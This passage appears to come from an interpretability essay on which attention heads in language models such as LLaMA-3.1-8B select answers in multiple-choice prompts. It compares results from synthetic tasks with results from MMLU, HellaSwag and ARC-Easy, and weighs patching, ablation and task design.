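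Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of a trait disagree. Both measures may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last is easy to overlook. "Selecting an option by its content" could cover matching words, recalling facts and judging whether a story makes sense, each relying on partly different heads. In that case SSD and HellaSwag would be measuring different abilities, and neither would be wrong about which heads matter.

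### Heads that score high on neither

Together, the two lists for LLaMA-3.1-8B contain 42 different heads, which leaves 982 on neither list. Most of those 982 probably have little to do with choosing an option, but some could do other necessary work, such as turning a chosen position into a letter.

Both lists use scores taken at the line break, so both could omit the same heads if some heads select the right option at another token. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that scores taken at the option's letter were almost useless when the prompt had no worked examples. With five examples, certain heads did well at the letter, and the researchers suggest that there are several types of select-and-copy head.

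Patching is the best way to separate these cases because it doesn't require guessing where a head attends. If patching a head changes the model's choice, the head matters despite its low scores. The next step would be to see which tokens it attends to.

### What agreement leaves open

Even perfect agreement about a head wouldn't show that the model needs it, because another head may do the same job. Tulchinskii and colleagues removed heads in groups, so their ablations don't show whether the model needs any individual head. The head may also do other things, as the answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does in general text.

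Agreement would not show that the list is complete either. In the invented example, each test finds 18 of the 20 genuine heads, but only about 16 pass both. Requiring agreement reduces the share of false positives in the list but leaves out more genuine heads, and it leaves out still more if both tests overlook the same thing, such as the option's letter.

The result may not hold in other formats either. In cloze prompting, the prompt doesn't list the options, and researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each one as a continuation. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared this method with the QK-score on questions with four options. Without worked examples, the two were close on MMLU, at 38% for cloze prompting and 35% for the QK-score. On HellaSwag, cloze prompting reached 52% and the QK-score 38%.

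Cloze prompts don't list the answer options, so a head that selects from a list can't produce the answer. The model must use some other mechanism, which on HellaSwag is more accurate than the best head. Agreement between SSD and HellaSwag in the list format is therefore weak evidence about how the model evaluates an ending in ordinary text.

### Changing one feature at a time

SSD and MMLU differ in so many ways that a head's failure on one of them is hard to interpret. Intermediate questions would make it easier. The Louvre question could provide four versions, by varying whether the question repeats the answer and whether the wrong options are related to it:

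| | Random wrong options | Related wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Question repeats the answer | Which option corresponds to "Paris"? Paris, coins, ion, optimal | Which option corresponds to "Paris"? Paris, Lyon, Geneva, Vichy |
| Question requires a fact | Where is the Louvre museum? Paris, coins, ion, optimal | Where is the Louvre museum? Paris, Lyon, Geneva, Vichy |

The top left version is an SSD item and the bottom right one is the original MMLU question. A head that succeeds in the top row and fails in the bottom row either relies on repetition or lacks the fact. A head that succeeds in the left column and fails in the right one encodes only roughly what the answer should be. For example, it could succeed on the bottom left version by encoding only that the answer is a place.

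All four versions are needed because the two features could interact. A head might work with related options when the answer is repeated, and with a factual question when the other options are random, but fail when a factual question has related options. Testing only one of the two intermediate versions between SSD and MMLU would not reveal this interaction.

A program could make these versions from any MMLU question with short options, so items would be plentiful. Zhao and colleagues varied their long-document tasks in a similar way, and the more realistic versions didn't always lead to better performance.

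### Options before the question

The LessWrong post on Llama 3 models tested what happens when the options come before the question, to find out whether models rely on a "correct answer feature", a signal at the end of each option that shows how good the option is. The post first gives a theoretical objection to this idea. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't judge the first option until it has seen the second. If the question comes after the options, the model can't judge any of them when it processes them.

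The experiments used three combinations of model and task, all with at least 90% accuracy whether the question or the options came first. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered science questions from ARC-Easy, with 98.6% accuracy when the question came first and 91.8% when the options did. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did a vocabulary task. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B had to find a given word among the options, which is nearly the same task as SSD, and made no mistakes in either order.

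For each combination, the author listed the heads that together produced 80% of the direct effect on the right answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, with the most important heads ranked the same. The author concludes that a correct answer feature can't be the main mechanism, since the model uses the same heads even when such a feature is impossible.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. As with Chinchilla, the heads with the largest direct effects could match even if the model judged the options in two different ways, and the author acknowledges that the method could miss this difference. Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders may also have excluded the models that depend most on such a feature. On one task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the options came first.

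*When Models Decide and When They Bind* found a correctness signal at the line breaks. This also suggests a more limited conclusion, that models may use the signal when they can and another method when they can't. The same late heads may produce the letter in both cases.

The post uses a synthetic task and a real one, but on different models, so its results can't show whether the two tasks depend on the same heads. Running SSD and ARC-Easy on one model, in both orders, would test this. Measuring the QK-score as well as the direct effect would include heads that act before the model produces a letter.

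### Regular patterns in natural data

Natural data sometimes has the regularity that makes synthetic questions useful. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, studied attention heads using Java code. Software can use Java's grammar to find every closing bracket, variable name or number in a file. The researchers hid one such item at a time and had a model fill it in, which gave them thousands of similar tasks with known answers without anyone having to write them.

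Some researchers argue that hand-made prompts leave out the noise and irrelevant context of real data, so findings from them may not generalise. They tested StarCoder2, a family of code models whose training data is public, so they could choose code the models had not been trained on. This would be harder with the LLaMA models, because Meta has not published their training data.

The study covered ten completion tasks and a control in which the input was random tokens. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of which the model had completed correctly. The researchers trained a neural network to summarise each head's attention pattern, grouped similar patterns together, and used the groups to predict whether a completion was correct. The predictions were right between 55% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative heads differed from task to task.

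Few recognisable patterns remained on the random tokens. This is a discriminant test, because a pattern that appeared equally often on meaningless input couldn't be a sign that a head was doing something useful with the code.

Katzy and colleagues also set some of the informative heads to zero. On a sample where the model had originally been right half the time, removing a small number of heads raised accuracy by up to 13.6 percentage points. Removing too many left the model with no correct completions. Removing a head could raise accuracy whether its patterns had predicted correct or incorrect completions, so how well a head predicts success is a poor guide to what it contributes. The researchers say their method finds patterns rather than explanations.

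The study didn't compare these heads with heads from a synthetic test, but its design would suit such a comparison. Suppose a piece of Java code defines several variables, and only one of them fits in the hidden position. The model has to choose among earlier items by their content, as it does on MMLU, but there are no option letters and no "Answer:" at the end. If a head did well on SSD, MMLU and this task, the multiple-choice layout would be unlikely to explain its performance.

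### Whether to start with synthetic or real data

Synthetic questions are a good starting point for studying the multiple-choice format itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues used their colour task to separate a model's skill with the format from its performance on a particular dataset, which helped them narrow down when in training Olmo learned the format. With MMLU alone, they couldn't have told whether an early version of the model lacked the skill or just didn't know the answers.

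*When Models Decide and When They Bind* shows the advantage of starting with real questions. In the colour task, correct and incorrect options formed clearly separate groups inside the model. The paper notes that this might only reflect whether a colour had appeared in the question, so the researchers trained their probe on real questions from ARC-Easy, where repeated words are less of a clue. On ARC-Easy, however, the groups were visible only in some layers.

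The evidence favours starting with real data to find the heads that matter on real questions. The English SSD list omits most of the heads on the real-set list, and testing the SSD heads on real questions afterwards can't recover the omitted ones. Synthetic selection doesn't save much time either, since scoring every head in LLaMA-3.1-8B on 500 labelled questions took between two and seven minutes per dataset.

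Synthetic questions are more useful after the heads have been selected, for finding out what those heads respond to, which is how Luger and colleagues used their artificial sentences about cities. Starting with SSD makes more sense when there are no labelled questions for the task, provided that the list of candidates is long enough to include heads that SSD ranks too low.
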